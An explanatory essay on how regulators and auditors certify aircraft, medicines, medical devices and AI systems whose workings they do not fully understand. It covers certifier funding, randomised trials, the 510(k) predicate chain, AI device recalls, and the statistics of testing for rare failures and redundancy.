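# How regulators and auditors certify systems they do not understand

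## What certification is, and the ways a certifier can fail to understand

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, firm or process meets stated requirements. Governments demand it before an airliner may carry passengers or a company may sell a medicine. Most passengers and patients rely on it without thinking about it, but certifiers promise less than the public may suppose. In 1990 Leroy Keith, a manager in the aircraft certification service of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told an international safety seminar that the FAA "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety." Keith added that responsibility for safe design, operation and maintenance lies with each manufacturer and airline. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, the sociologist Downer (2009) starts from this remark and asks why a country would keep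 a technology regulator that leaves safety to the manufacturers.

The U.S. Supreme Court had given a legal answer six years before Keith spoke, in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the families sued the US government. They argued that its aviation agency had been negligent in 1958, when it certified the 707 with a towel bin that could not contain a fire, although the agency's own rules required it to. The Court rejected the claims because Congress had left the agency free to decide how closely to check manufacturers. It said the FAA's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it".

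On this view, the agency certified in 1958 that Boeing had shown the design, plans, specifications and performance data to conform to minimum standards, which is a narrower claim than that the aircraft was safe. A certificate records a judgement about evidence, made against written rules. If the rules leave out a danger, or nobody examines some of the evidence, a product with a valid certificate can still kill people.

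### From requirement to certificate

Most certification follows one pattern, which Carnahan and Phelps set out in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Someone writes a requirement, someone produces evidence, someone judges that evidence, someone signs a statement, and someone may go on watching the product afterwards. ("Conformity assessment" is their name for all of this. In European law it means, more narrowly, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements, whether the maker or an outside body carries it out.)

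Legislators usually set the aim of a requirement and leave the detail to a regulator or a standards organisation. In 1958 the US Congress called for minimum standards for the design, materials, workmanship, construction and performance of aircraft, and the FAA writes them. The form of the requirement affects how much a certifier needs to know. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe. A design standard might specify copper of a given gauge and diameter. A performance standard might require that the pipe withstand a given pressure, and describe a test for it, so that the manufacturer may use any material that passes. A certifier using the performance standard can approve a pipe without knowing much about how it was made. But the approval covers only what the standard covers. If a standard for coffee pots covers only the cord, a pot with a dangerous heating element can meet it.

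Even a requirement that looks simple can rest on disputed judgements. Before the FAA certifies a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon at a required 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet, because aircraft often hit birds at speeds above 200. The FAA answered that 200 knots is the harsher test, since at that speed the fan blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. Downer points out that the right speed depends on how a particular blade fractures, which specialists also dispute, and that bird speed is one parameter of one test of one part of an aeroplane.

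Most of the evidence comes from the maker. It can include tests, inspections, or an audit, in which someone other than the responsible party examines evidence against stated criteria and writes a report. One manufacturer estimated around 1980 that to certify a new wide-body airliner, it would send the FAA about 300,000 engineering drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports, and would put the aircraft through about 80 major ground tests and 1,600 hours of test flights.

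The regulator's staff then have to judge all this. At the time of the *Varig* ruling, the FAA had fewer than 400 engineers for the work. Under the manual in force when the 707 was certified, complete checking was considered impossible. Engineers were to assume that the applicant had checked everything, look at its methods and the completeness of its data, and sample the rest. A manufacturer with a good record got a lighter check than a newcomer. In an account of its process updated in July 2025, the FAA counts more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other professionals in its certification service, and says that certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years. These people also oversee nearly every other civil aviation product in the country. The agency therefore shares the judging with designees, people or organisations, often the manufacturer's own,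 that certify on its behalf. After the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the FAA with its European counterpart and found that both rely on manufacturers when they certify a design.

The next step is attestation, a signed statement that something is so. Carnahan and Phelps call it a supplier's declaration when the manufacturer signs for its own product. They consider this suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the law can punish the supplier and get the product off the market. They call it certification only when an independent body signs. An airliner needs several certificates. The FAA approves the basic design with a type certificate and accepts that the factory can accurately reproduce it with a production certificate. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it may fly, and a major change to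 the design requires a supplemental certificate.

Monitoring products after certification is the step that varies most. For radio transmitters, the US Federal Communications Commission approves private bodies to certify devices. These bodies must later sample certified devices from suppliers or the market, check whether they still conform, and report their findings every year.

Accreditors vouch for private certifiers, as well as laboratories and inspectors, by examining them and formally recognising those that are competent and independent. In the European Union, a government can then authorise an accredited private organisation to carry out conformity assessments, which makes it a notified body. In the United States, accreditation is often optional. According to *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide from ANSI, the national standards institute, laboratories and certifiers choose whether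 to seek it based on their clients' needs. The accreditor at the top of the hierarchy declares its own compliance with the standard for accreditors, sometimes with a review by peers from other organisations.

### Who pays

Manufacturers usually pay for private certification in the United States, according to ANSI, and public money is used only if an agency runs its own programme. Large regulators also get much of their income from the industries they regulate. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, tells applicants that European law requires it to charge for certificates and approvals. Its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) puts income from fees and charges at about €171 million, against an EU subsidy of €45 million. For the same year, the European Medicines Agency's *Funding* page lists a budget of €615.5 million, of which around 91.5% comes from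 fees and charges.

In the United States, the balance between company fees and public money is more even. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), fees supply $3.641 billion of the $7.069 billion that the FDA, the US medicines regulator, may spend in the 2026 fiscal year. Fees make up a larger share of the budget for its human drugs programme, $1.813 billion of $2.498 billion. For the review of new prescription drugs, the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* lists $1.360 billion from fees and about $399 million from taxpayers.

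A regulator that depends on its industry for money has a reason to keep that industry content. Some funding arrangements weaken this incentive. The FDA pools its prescription drug fees, so no company directly funds the review of its own drug. It charges application fees on submission, before anyone knows the outcome. It may not collect the fees unless public spending on drug review stays above a legal minimum. An auditor that a single firm hires and can replace has weaker protection against this incentive.

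### Three ways of not understanding

Money and staff numbers explain only some of what certifiers fail to check, because "the certifier does not understand the system" can describe three different situations.

One way a certifier can fail to understand a system is through a skills gap, where the maker has knowledge that the certifier lacks. The Boeing 747-400, a late-1980s airliner, had a highly advanced flight management computer system. An internal FAA review in 1989, which Downer cites, concluded that the agency's staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or to verify that Boeing had met the rules. The staff delegated practically all of that work. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, had already found a skills gap in 1980. After talking to certification engineers on both sides,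 it concluded that the industry had greater technical competence and more up-to-date knowledge than the agency. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) reports that finding and adds that the FAA had not since given its staff the guidance, expert help and training they needed to catch up.

In an access gap, the certifier could understand the system but does not get to see it. Any competent inspector could have judged whether the towel bin on the Boeing 707 would contain a fire, but the U.S. Supreme Court found no indication in the record that anyone from the agency, or anyone acting for it, had ever examined the bin. The obstacle there was the number of parts. Elsewhere it may be secrecy, as when a firm refuses to show an outside auditor the source code of its software.

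The last situation is an unexplained system, one that nobody can explain, including its maker. The clearest example is a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developers run a training process that adjusts an immense quantity of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They are skilled and can read every one of those numbers, and researchers have worked out what some of the internal parts do. But in general the developers still cannot say why the model gives one answer rather than another, or use the numbers to predict how it will behave in an untested situation.

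This is a different kind of problem from a gap in skills or access, where someone understands the system but the regulator does not. A regulator can address that gap by hiring people who have the knowledge, training its own staff, deputising the maker's engineers, or getting a law that opens the maker's files. These measures transfer existing knowledge, so they can't supply an explanation that nobody has. A deputised engineer from the company that built a model can report how it was trained and how it scored on tests, but knows little more than the regulator about why it works.

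Engineers do not fully understand aircraft either, so the difference between aircraft and trained models is partly a matter of degree, and many real systems fall somewhere in between. One engineer complained to Downer that the electronics on a large jet "work or don't work given the phase of the moon or something". Still, an engineer can open a misbehaving box of aircraft electronics and compare each part with a written specification of what it is for, whereas nobody wrote such a specification for the inside of a trained model. The three conditions can also occur together. An outside auditor of an AI model may know less than its developers, see less than they do, and face a system that even the developers cannot explain.

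### AI as designer and AI as product

AI enters certification in two ways that are easily confused. The product being certified may be something an AI designed, such as an aircraft bracket, a drug molecule or an ordinary computer program, or it may be an AI model.

An AI-designed system may be open to inspection even if how the AI arrived at the design is obscure. An engineer can measure a bracket, calculate the loads on it and break a few samples. A chemist can establish the structure of a molecule, and a programmer can read a program line by line. The usual requirements apply whoever or whatever produced the design. But there may be no one who can explain the reasons for the design, whereas a human designer can tell an inspector which alternatives failed and where the margins are thin. If an AI system wrote a million-line program and no employee has read it, the maker has created its own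 access gap, which it could close by reading the code.

An AI model is often harder to inspect, because opening it up reveals only numbers. AI can also design a product that contains an AI model, such as a medical scanner whose software learned to recognise tumours from examples. The scanner's casing and electronics are open to ordinary inspection, but the learned part may not be.

### What certifiers use in place of understanding

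Certifiers faced these difficulties long before AI, and they have developed several substitutes for understanding. Medicines regulators judge a drug by what happens to the patients who take it in trials, whether or not anyone knows how it works. Engineers run a system many times under demanding conditions and count the failures. In process assurance, certifiers base their confidence in a product on evidence of how its makers specified, built and checked it. A regulator can also rely on the expertise of the maker's own staff by using some of them as designees. Trading firms carry out self-assessments of their algorithms and keep a record that the regulator can request. Bank supervisors compare the forecasts of a bank's risk model with the losses that follow. An auditor may accept another auditor's report instead of examining the system, which lengthens the chain of reliance. Because some auditing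 may be little more than ritual, an authority can order a back-check, a second and independent measurement of something an auditor has already reported. A design that has been in use for years has a service record, the history of its failures and successes. The newest substitute is an AI tool that does part of the checking, sometimes on a system that another AI designed.

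## Medicines and medical devices approved on results rather than mechanism

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts had calmed ten patients with mania. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and its US label still lists the mechanism as unknown. Lithium inhibits several enzymes, but researchers have not agreed on which of these effects, if any, steadies mood. The drug becomes poisonous at doses not far above the useful one, so doctors measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose, which they can do without knowing how it works.

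US law allows this because it makes approval depend on a drug's effects. Since 1962 a company has had to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The statute, quoted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. The definition does not require the company to show how the drug works. The FDA's regulations, as printed by GPO (2012), do not list an unknown mechanism among the grounds for refusing a drug, which include inadequate safety tests, results that show the drug to be unsafe, and a lack of substantial evidence that it works.

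The law is much stricter about comparison. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, which concerned the agency's refusal to approve the drug Cothyrobal, the court treated uncontrolled or partly controlled studies as insufficient proof on their own. Cade's report would have failed this test. Episodes of mania end without treatment, so a doctor who sees ten treated patients improve cannot tell how many would have improved anyway.

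### How a random draw replaces knowledge of mechanism

Suppose eight people have an illness from which only some recover within a month. An investigator draws four names from a hat, gives those four a drug, and gives the other four a dummy pill, or placebo. A month later, all four on the drug have recovered and nobody on the placebo has.

If the drug does nothing, the four who recovered would have recovered on either pill, and the investigator happened to draw exactly their names for the drug. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four people from eight, and only one gives this result. A useless drug would therefore look this good in one trial out of 70, or about 1.4% of the time.

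The calculation contains no biology. The investigator does not need to know who was going to recover, or why, because the draw spreads every cause of recovery across the two groups by chance, including causes that nobody has thought of. The control group shows what happens without the drug, which an investigator could otherwise work out only from a thorough understanding of the disease. (The draw protects only the start of the trial. If patients or doctors know who is taking what, their hopes can affect the results, so most large drug trials are double-blind: neither side knows until the end.)

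Eight patients are enough only when the result is perfect. If three of the four people on the drug recover and one of the four on the placebo does, a useless drug would look at least this good in 17 of the 70 possible draws, or 24%. In a trial of 80 people with the same proportions, 30 of 40 recovering on the drug and 10 of 40 on the placebo, a useless drug would look this good in fewer than one in 10,000 draws.

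Investigators conventionally accept a result if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A useless drug then has a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of appearing to help in a single trial. For decades the FDA usually asked for two independent trials, which reduces the chance that a useless drug appears to help in both to 1 in 1,600.

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced for the FDA, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), that it would now normally accept one well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that this changes policy but not the statute, since Congress has permitted single-trial approvals since 1997. Such approvals were already common, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines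 of 2020 reached the market with one pivotal trial. In June 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft guidance, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes as broadening the cases in which one trial should be enough. Former senior officials interviewed for Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

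A single trial can be very convincing when the effect is large, as the 80-patient example shows. The new default matters most for drugs that only just pass. It also gives mechanism a small role. Prasad and Makary count mechanistic science as one kind of confirmatory evidence, so a company that knows how its drug works may be able to use that knowledge in place of a second trial.

### What a trial needs, and what it misses

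Trials work only if investigators can measure an outcome within a reasonable time. They can score a patient's skin after 16 weeks, but slower ageing would be much harder to show. This is one reason a company that wants to treat ageing may start with a disease. Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of the AI drug-design company Insilico Medicine, hopes to treat ageing in general, but the company is first testing its leading drug on a lung disease that Zhavoronkov calls a "gateway indication".

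Trials also need many similar patients. A treatment built to correct one child's own mutation has no comparison group and may never have one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a different approach that the FDA proposed for such individualised therapies in February 2026. It is roughly the reverse of the lithium case. Because the FDA cannot count results across many patients, it gives weight, as the framework's name suggests, to a convincing account of why the treatment should work.

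The product must also stay the same. Trial evidence applies to tablets made a year later because a factory can make the same molecule again, and the FDA may refuse to approve a drug if the manufacturing controls cannot guarantee this consistency. If the manufacturer changes the product without disclosing it, as the French company PIP did when it filled breast implants with industrial silicone, the earlier evidence no longer applies to what patients receive.

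Even a good trial with 1,000 volunteers will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Trials also tend to leave out people who are very ill or take many other medicines. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

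Reports of side effects helped reveal the danger of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that the FDA approved in 1997. Some patients suffered a severe breakdown of muscle, particularly at high doses or when they also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. Doctors could connect this harm with cerivastatin because it was unusual and dramatic. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the drug in August 2001, by which time the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths in the United States.

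Reports of suspected side effects are much weaker evidence when the illness is common. Many older people have heart attacks, so a doctor has little reason to blame one on a painkiller. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was on the US market for five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a randomised trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those on placebo. Reports lack a control group, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. They can raise a suspicion with little effort, but confirming it often takes another study with a control group.

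### Trials of drugs that AI designed

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that blocks a protein called TYK2. *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of drugs for bowel disease, calls it AI-designed, but the head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, has declined to call it the first AI-approved drug. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

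Takeda, which now owns zasocitinib, tested it in two large phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company applies for approval. Both trials were randomised and double-blind, and compared the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an existing pill. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) gives the results at week 16.

| Share of patients at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
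| Clear or almost clear skin, trial of 693 people | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, trial of 1,108 people | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Any adverse event | 62.1% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Serious adverse event | 3.0% | 1.5% | under 1% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of more than 50 percentage points in trials of this size, and the second trial's results are almost identical to the first's. Nearly half of the people on placebo had an adverse event, so most of the 62.1% who had one on zasocitinib would probably have had one anyway. The FDA has to weigh the higher rate of serious events against the benefit. It expects to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a further trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, against 14% for Sotyktu, a rival drug with the same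 target.

Rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, has a stronger claim to be AI-designed but is at an earlier stage. Its developers used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that they reached a candidate for testing roughly 18 months after identifying the target. They then gave it to 78 healthy volunteers. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the AI system generated molecules to bond with a particular point on the protein, and the design also fills a deep pocket in it. Researchers can therefore say more about how rentosertib should work than about how lithium does, but the FDA has approved lithium, while rentosertib's developers still have to show that it helps patients.

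The early results are encouraging but come from a small trial. In a 12-week phase 2a trial in China, investigators divided 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the average amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. With about 18 people in each group, a few unusual patients could shift those averages considerably.

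Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the phase 3 trial in July 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI lists the first patient's treatment as starting in September. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, with results due in late 2029. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional". Zhavoronkov told reporters that AI speeds up the work before human trials, but that development then moves at the usual pace.

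The traditional design makes sense because a useless drug's chance of passing does not depend on where the drug came from. In the eight-patient example, the 1 in 70 came from the draw, and it would be the same whether a chemist designed the molecule, a computer generated it or somebody found it in a plant. Clever drug design can still make success more likely.

It would be risky to trust a drug's design instead of its trial results. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage might not last. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dosage, so a molecule can do well there and still fail later because its target has little to do with the disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it never got past an early trial. Failure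 is normal for drugs of every origin. FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI imply that only six or seven of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 get through phase 3.

AI could still weaken the system by increasing the number of candidates. If companies tested 1,600 useless drugs in one trial each, about 40 would pass at the conventional threshold, compared with about one if each drug had to pass two trials. Earlier trials would eliminate some of them, and the cost of large trials limits how many a company can run. But the argument for a second trial, or for a stricter threshold, gets stronger as plausible candidates become cheaper to produce.

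### Devices cleared because they resemble earlier devices

Most medical devices reach the US market on much less evidence. The highest-risk ones, such as replacement heart valves, generally need clinical data. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker uses the 510(k) route and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new questions of safety and is about as safe and effective. The Supreme Court described the process in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

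The predicate device may also have been cleared by comparison with an earlier one. One maker can show that device B resembles device A, which may have been on sale before Congress first required such reviews in 1976. Another maker can then show that device C resembles B. Each difference may be small enough to satisfy a reviewer, but the differences can add up. There may never have been a trial of any device in the chain.

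*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces DePuy's ASR XL implant back through 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one by then.

One bad hip implant does not show that the 510(k) route is unsafe. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites a 2021 study in which most recalls of high-risk devices involved 510(k) clearances, but that is to be expected because most devices take this route. Kadakia and colleagues made a more useful comparison in *JAMA* in 2023. They found that 510(k) devices whose predicates had been through the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to be recalled at that level themselves as devices whose predicates had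 not. The study cannot prove that the fault passed from one device to the next, because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others. It does show that a predicate's poor record is a warning about later devices based on it, and that the FDA still cleared those devices.

### AI devices and their recalls

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 by mid-2025. Many help radiologists read scans. Nearly all the listed devices came through the 510(k) route. As *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out, this route does not require makers to test a device on patients in advance. Some makers run a trial anyway, some test the software on stored patient data, and some report no clinical validation.

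*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined the 903 devices then on the FDA's list. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically 1.2 years after the FDA authorised them. Clinical performance studies were on record for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, compared with about half of AI devices in general. If half of the 903 had such studies, makers recalled roughly 3% of the devices with a study and nearly 7% of those without one. Testing may explain the difference by catching faults early, but 43 recalls are few, and companies that run studies may be more careful in other ways.

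*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* matched a slightly later list of 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the commonest cause. Faults that appear so soon are often ones that a trial before clearance could have found. (A recall does not always mean that anyone was hurt or that hospitals returned the device. The maker may only have had to correct the software.)

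Recall figures also depend on somebody noticing the fault. Device makers must report serious incidents to an FDA database, and clinicians can choose to. People notice when a scanner overheats, but a doctor may not notice that software misses one tumour in 50, because the doctor has no second reading to compare it with. The rate of serious faults in AI devices could therefore be higher than the recall rate.

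### Approving changes before they happen

Unlike a tablet, medical software keeps changing after approval. Its makers may retrain an AI model on new scans or adapt it to another manufacturer's machine. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* found that software changes were a notable contributor to recalls of AI devices, and called for thorough verification after each change. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission, which protects patients from untested versions but delays improvements. A maker may also put off fixing a weak model to avoid the paperwork.

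In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results each must achieve, and what the risks are. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can release later versions that stay within the plan and needs a new submission only for changes outside it.

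In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to tell the person holding an ultrasound probe how to move it to get a usable picture of the heart. In one test, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged whether the images were good enough to assess the heart. The maker's submission also included a plan for future modifications. Under such a plan, a company might retrain the software on more scans and release the new version only if novices still obtained usable images as often as before.

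Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. If a company checks version after version against the same stored scans, it will eventually pick one that suits those scans but does less well on new patients. A sound plan therefore needs test data that the developers have not used, and a limit on how far the device may drift from the version the FDA reviewed. Without that limit, a company could make a series of small changes to a single device, much like the chain of predicates behind the ASR hip, but with no regulator reviewing each change.

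## What testing can prove about rare failures

A drug trial can miss a rare side effect because it has too few volunteers. Testing an aircraft computer or an AI model has the same limit, since too few test runs can miss a rare failure.

Suppose a product fails in a fraction p of trials, and no trial affects the next. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could still be, and so looks for the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

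(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If none of the 1,000 volunteers in a drug trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no cases would have been less than 5%, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

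Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that did not appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the volunteers were over 80 and none of them had the side effect, its rate among patients over 80 could still be 5%.

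### One failure in a billion hours

For a machine that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. If the machine runs for t hours without failing, its failure rate is below 3/t per hour with 95% confidence.

According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), the FAA wants every safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Engineers call this ultra-high reliability. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because each aircraft has many such systems and a fleet flies for many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in the fleet.

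To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the target of no more than one failure per billion hours on average, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) gives a smaller figure of 114,000 years, from the computer scientist John Rushby. That is one billion hours, and a run of that length without a failure would leave the tester only 63% confident, because a system that fails at the target rate has a 37% chance of completing it. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but a thousand copies running day and night would still need 342 years.

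Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion in a different way. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about the system and learns only by watching it. After t hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of a further s hours without one at t/(t + s). To have even odds that the system will run for another billion hours without failing, the observer must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the opinion. In one of their examples, someone who wants even odds that a system will last a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, has to believe in those odds before testing starts.

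Such a belief needs evidence of its own, and Littlewood and Strigini find the usual kinds too weak. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, similar reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding. Safety margins don't carry over from bridges to software. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so a program that has handled a million combinations can still fail on the next, even if that one looks no harder.

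Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time on a command and control system rose nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, takes a program from which testers had removed six bugs and projects the trend forward. The program would reach ultra-high reliability once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

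Testing can prove much more about systems that rarely have to act. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has a huge number of chances to fail. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something has gone wrong, so engineers can set its target as a failure rate per emergency. To show that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 10,000, they need to run 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure, which is tedious but possible.

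*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, even though, according to another part of the standard, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts

Engineers get past this limit by testing individual parts as far as they can and then calculating how often a combination of parts would fail.

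Downer gives the example of two parts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, where either part can do the job alone. If the failures are independent, the chance that both parts fail is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 failure-free trials of each part to support this figure. They would need about 300 million failure-free trials of the pair to show it directly.

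Now suppose that one in every hundred failures has a cause that disables both parts. Shared causes alone then make the pair fail about once in a million periods, roughly 100 times as often as we would expect from multiplying the two parts' failure rates. Adding a third or fourth part will not help if the same cause disables those too. A fault that defeats two or more supposedly independent safeguards at once is called a common-cause error.

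Downer describes several aerospace cases in which a single cause affected every redundant part. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The crew restarted the engines and landed safely. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the rings that stop leaks. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the guidance computer produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. The identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later.

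One remedy is to have separate teams write different versions of a program. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. (AI tools that check one another's work can share errors in a similar way.) Using different versions still improves reliability, but by less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates together.

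Testers cannot easily measure how often software versions fail together. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then accept independence and overstate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

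Extra parts can also add dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, and gives each engine a one in ten chance of failing on a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because four engines give more opportunities for an explosion. Boeing made a similar argument, with very different numbers, for putting only two engines on the 777.

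People can also rely on a calculated failure rate only as far as they can trust the calculation. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in ten million flights. The safety analysis was badly wrong for the other 10%, which crash once in 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new type without knowing which group it belongs to faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. Real airliners have proved about as reliable as their makers calculated, which Downer attributes largely to lessons from aircraft in service.

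### Whether the test resembles use

The arithmetic so far assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the product will meet in use. Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing whether this assumption holds the "problem of relevance". A test has to resemble use in the ways that matter, and nobody has a complete list of them. Downer gives the example of the US infantry's rifles, whose reliability data became much less useful when soldiers took the weapons to humid Vietnam.

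The test in which engineers fire birds into a jet engine has the same problem. The FAA cannot destroy an unlimited number of engines, so it tries to recreate the worst strike. Critics who wanted the bird fired at 250 knots instead of 200 were arguing about which strike is worst, and engineers face the same question when they try to decide where the bird should hit.

In a bird-strike test, the bird has to hit the engine at its most vulnerable point. For most modern engines, the usual concern is stress on the front edge of a fan blade. On some designs, the blade may be more likely to break at its root, or to twist so far that it hits the blade behind it. A faster or heavier bird can change which of these is the greatest danger, so engineers have to choose the speed and the point of impact together. The choice of bird matters too, because an engine built to survive birds of under 4 pounds may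 one day hit a 20-pound swan. Repeating the test with the same kind of bird at the same speed would make the FAA more confident that the engine survives that test, but not that it had chosen the right test.

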